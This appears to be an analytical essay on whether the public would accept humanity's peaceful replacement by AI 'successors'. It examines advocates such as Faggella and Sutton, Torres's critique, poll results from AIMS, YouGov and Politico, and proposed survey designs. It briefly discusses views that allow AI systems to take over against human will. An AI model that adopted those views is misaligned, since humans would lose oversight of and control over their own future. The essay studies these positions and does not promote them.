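Daniel Faggella, who hosted the symposium on a "Worthy Successor", wants the successor to be more capable and more morally valuable than all of humanity. According to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), he defines it as a posthuman intelligence so good that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, run the government and shape the future of life. Because this definition already includes approval, people polled on whether they would accept a worthy successor in this sense could only say yes or say that no AI could be one.

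Other supporters appeal to evolution or parenthood. Torres quotes Google cofounder Larry Page, who considers digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Prominent AI researcher Richard Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay whose writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". His position goes well beyond that of Shiller, who doesn't want anyone wiped out.

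Some people would support a successor only in desperate circumstances. *Why I am not a successionist* agrees that trying to build a worthy successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be better than us. Torres counts the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among the supporters of replacement, but the remark Torres quotes is also conditional. Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about superintelligences who care about each other and have fun.

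Many ordinary people may think an AI civilization would be better than an empty planet but much worse than humanity continuing, so a survey question about AI successors would have to specify which alternative they are being compared with.

Torres regards these views as "pro-extinctionism" and accuses their supporters of hiding this behind ambiguous language. *Terminal extinction* means that our species dies out, and *final extinction* means that it dies out without leaving successors. Someone who objects only to final extinction can sincerely say that we must prevent human extinction, yet be content for every human being to disappear as long as successors remain. Torres thinks this misleads the public, because most people take "humanity" to mean our species.

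In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres adds that most pessimists and environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary. The people Torres calls accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, hold a view that allows AI systems to take over against our will. Torres wants humans to resist any replacement within the next few centuries or millennia.

The charge that supporters disregard consent fits Sutton's reported answer but not Shiller's position. Torres quotes Shiller's call to "engineer our extinction" but leaves out that he opposes force. Some accelerationists also deny that they want to replace anyone. The investor Garry Tan says more technology means more humans as well as more AI systems, though Torres suspects such statements are marketing.

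### Problems with the optimistic prediction

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims became sterile instead of dying, which suggests that deaths weigh heavily in their judgments. But this result is about how much worse people find one catastrophe than another, so they could still strongly object to an ending in which nobody dies.

The formula for the two differences implies that if sterilizing a person is a tenth as bad as killing them, someone could choose the first difference in the sterilization version and still think the end of humanity is nearly as bad as 480 million killings, several times the death toll of the Second World War.

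Coleman and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the claim that people object mainly to the deaths. Their participants tended to think even painless extinction was bad, and two of the reasons they supported most strongly were the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations. AI systems might preserve that progress, but it is harder to see how they could fulfil the duty unless people came to count them among the future generations.

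A peaceful succession kills nobody by definition, but people asked to approve one in advance would have to believe that it would stay peaceful. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well* reports that 42% of Britons expect a superintelligence, an AI more capable than the smartest humans, to treat people poorly, while 15% expect it to treat them well. Readers of a story about a gentle handover may therefore imagine violence that the story leaves out. Their objection would be reasonable, but it would be to the risk of violence rather than to the ending in the story.

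The last step, from "less bad" to "little objection", is the weakest, because people can think one outcome is less bad than another and still strongly oppose both. Suppose a council wants to buy a woman's house at a fair price and knock it down to build a road. She would much prefer this to an arsonist burning the house down with her inside, but she may still fight the council through every court.

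To predict whether people would accept AI succession, we need to know how they compare it with humanity continuing. If nobody suffers in the handover, a person will judge that it makes the world worse if they believe the loss of whatever ends with humanity outweighs the value of the successors' civilization, and better if they believe the reverse. Experiments that remove the deaths from a catastrophe help show how bad people think it is for everyone to be killed, but they don't measure how much people value a successor civilization.

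Someone for whom S is greater than X might still refuse to allow succession. They may think nobody has the right to make this choice for everyone else, or that their own grandchildren should come before happier strangers. Shiller's respect for reproductive choice also means that a minority who still wanted children could prevent the extinction he recommends.

### What pollsters have asked

A poll that asks directly about a peaceful successor is hard to find. The closest is probably the Sentience Institute's survey of Americans, the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), which had 3,500 participants across one round in 2021 and two in 2023.

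In 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 70% supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in AIs". A ban on AI-enhanced humans had 71% support and a ban on robot-human hybrids had 72%, while 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

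These answers suggest that people would not welcome successors simply because they had once been human. Respondents opposed enhanced humans and hybrids, which keep some human biology, at least as much as they opposed sentient machines. They also opposed uploading, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues' participants gave lukewarm approval to a scientist who uploaded himself. People may tolerate one man's decision and still dislike the technology, or the detailed story may have persuaded some participants.

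The exact percentages are uncertain. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports 62% support for banning sentient AI in 2023, up from 58% in 2021. The difference between 62% and 70% may come from differences between the two 2023 survey rounds or from how the researchers counted undecided people. Results from later rounds are hard to find, so these figures describe opinion when far fewer people had used AI at work or at home.

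More recent polls have mostly asked how dangerous AI is. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans", and that 41% were "very" or "extremely" concerned. The 69% figure partly reflects the response scale, which offered three degrees of concern and only one option for people who were unconcerned. Domination also differs from replacement because it requires that humans still exist.

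In September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought this was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) loosely summarizes this as about two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", but the 63% includes people who chose a higher level of risk.

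The table adds three other polls from 2026, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

| Source | Date | Subject of the question | Result among Americans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
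| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% of voters think it likely |
| The Blaze | September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026 | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Mousicos | Published October 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half of voters opposed |

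The wording probably explains much of the spread from 27% to 73%, since people can be concerned about a house fire without thinking one likely. But asking about concern doesn't always produce a high figure. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were not. None of these questions describes a world in which humans voluntarily dwindle away and AI systems live on happily.

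Jain's poll came before the widely reported AI incidents of July 2026, and the last three polls in the table came after them. The polls' questions differ too much to show whether the incidents changed people's minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 with its latest poll. The share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. But the two polls are three years apart, which is too long to attribute the rise to that summer's incidents.

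Press articles that oppose succession don't have better data. Torres's Truthdig article cites two surveys that measure fear, one about climate change and another in which 55% of Americans were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Torres also says that most people mean our species when they talk about humanity, which is plausible, but cites no survey to support it. Vox calls for a new humanism to stop the "AI successionists" and quotes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Carson may well speak for the majority, but one remark can't show that.

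Torres says the wish to replace humans with AI has become "wildly popular within Silicon Valley" and supports this with quotations and a report of who attended Faggella's symposium. This evidence shows that the view has influential supporters, but not how many people in the industry share it.

### Fear, bans and rejection

Fearing AI, wanting to ban it and rejecting a peaceful successor are different attitudes. Fear involves a prediction about what AI will do, while support for a ban is a view about what governments should do now. Rejecting a peaceful successor means thinking that, even if everything went as promised, a world without humans would be worse or nobody should bring it about.

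Suppose Carla expects AI to turn on us and would vote for a ban tomorrow. She would still be glad if someone could prove to her that humanity would freely choose to end and that a kind and happy AI civilization would follow. David thinks AI is perfectly safe and opposes any ban, but he can't bear the thought of a planet without people. A pollster who asks about danger and bans would wrongly count Carla as an opponent of AI succession and David as a likely supporter.

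Polls also show that many people who see a risk of extinction from AI don't treat AI as a priority or support pausing its development. In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so without listing AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity but only 48% wanted to pause its development, so at least 15% saw the risk and didn't back a pause.

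People can also support a ban on sentient AI out of sympathy for AI systems. In the AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% supported legal rights for it. If the same people answered the questions about respect and about a ban, at least 40% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone who expects people to mistreat machines that can feel has a good reason to oppose building them. Half of the Britons in YouGov's poll expected people to treat an AI with human-like feelings poorly.

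Researchers who want to measure rejection directly should also choose carefully where they recruit participants. Users of Prolific, the recruitment website that supplied many of the participants in the extinction experiments, see less risk in AI than the general public and show less moral concern for it, even after adjusting for demographic differences. Seeing less risk should make them more willing to accept AI successors, but caring less about AI systems should make them find less consolation in those successors. We therefore can't tell whether a Prolific sample would overstate or understate the public's acceptance of succession.

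### Whether the public would never accept it

People fear AI, support banning the most advanced kinds, and tend to think even painless extinction is bad, so a proposal for peaceful AI succession would probably be unpopular if people voted on it today. But the polls don't show that the public would never accept succession.

A few sentences about the long term were enough to change many people's judgments about extinction, and the wording of a question about succession could matter just as much. "AI systems replace the last humans" and "our artificial children carry on what we began" might describe the same events, so a pollster who used only one wording would learn little about how firm people's answers were.

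Acceptance could also grow for reasons unrelated to whether succession would be good. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that thinking about rapid AI progress together with its dangers is painful, and that ideas which relieve this discomfort will tend to spread. A person who comes to see humanity's replacement as noble or inevitable no longer has to fear it. This hypothesis about cultural change would be hard to test before the change happened. If it is right, a future poll showing majority support for succession might reflect people's need for comfort more than any new evidence about the successors.

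The strongest reason to think people might sometimes accept AI succession is how much they care about a good future. Most participants in the utopia version found extinction uniquely bad, but they had read about a happy future for humans. Some may value happiness and peace wherever they occur, and others only among humans. Published experiments that distinguish these two groups are hard to find.

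Researchers could start by adding a successor to the utopia version. The only change would be that, after extinction, AI systems that had nothing to do with the catastrophe build an equally happy civilization. The second difference would then be greater only when

X − S > 0.6D.

If about as many people as before found extinction uniquely bad, most of them would see little value in a good future without humans (S would be close to zero), and the promise of happy successors would do little to persuade them to accept AI succession. If far fewer did, many people must see real value in such a future. The researchers should also ask participants whether they believed that the AI systems were happy.

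Even a sharp fall wouldn't mean that people accept AI succession. Someone might think that losing the human utopia is as bad as the killing of everyone alive (X = D), and that the successors would make up for half of that loss (S = 0.5D). Without the successors, this person finds extinction uniquely bad, because the loss of D is more than 0.6D. With them, the net loss is 0.5D, so the person no longer finds extinction uniquely bad. But if AI systems replaced humanity peacefully, the same person would still see a net loss as bad as the killing of four billion people.
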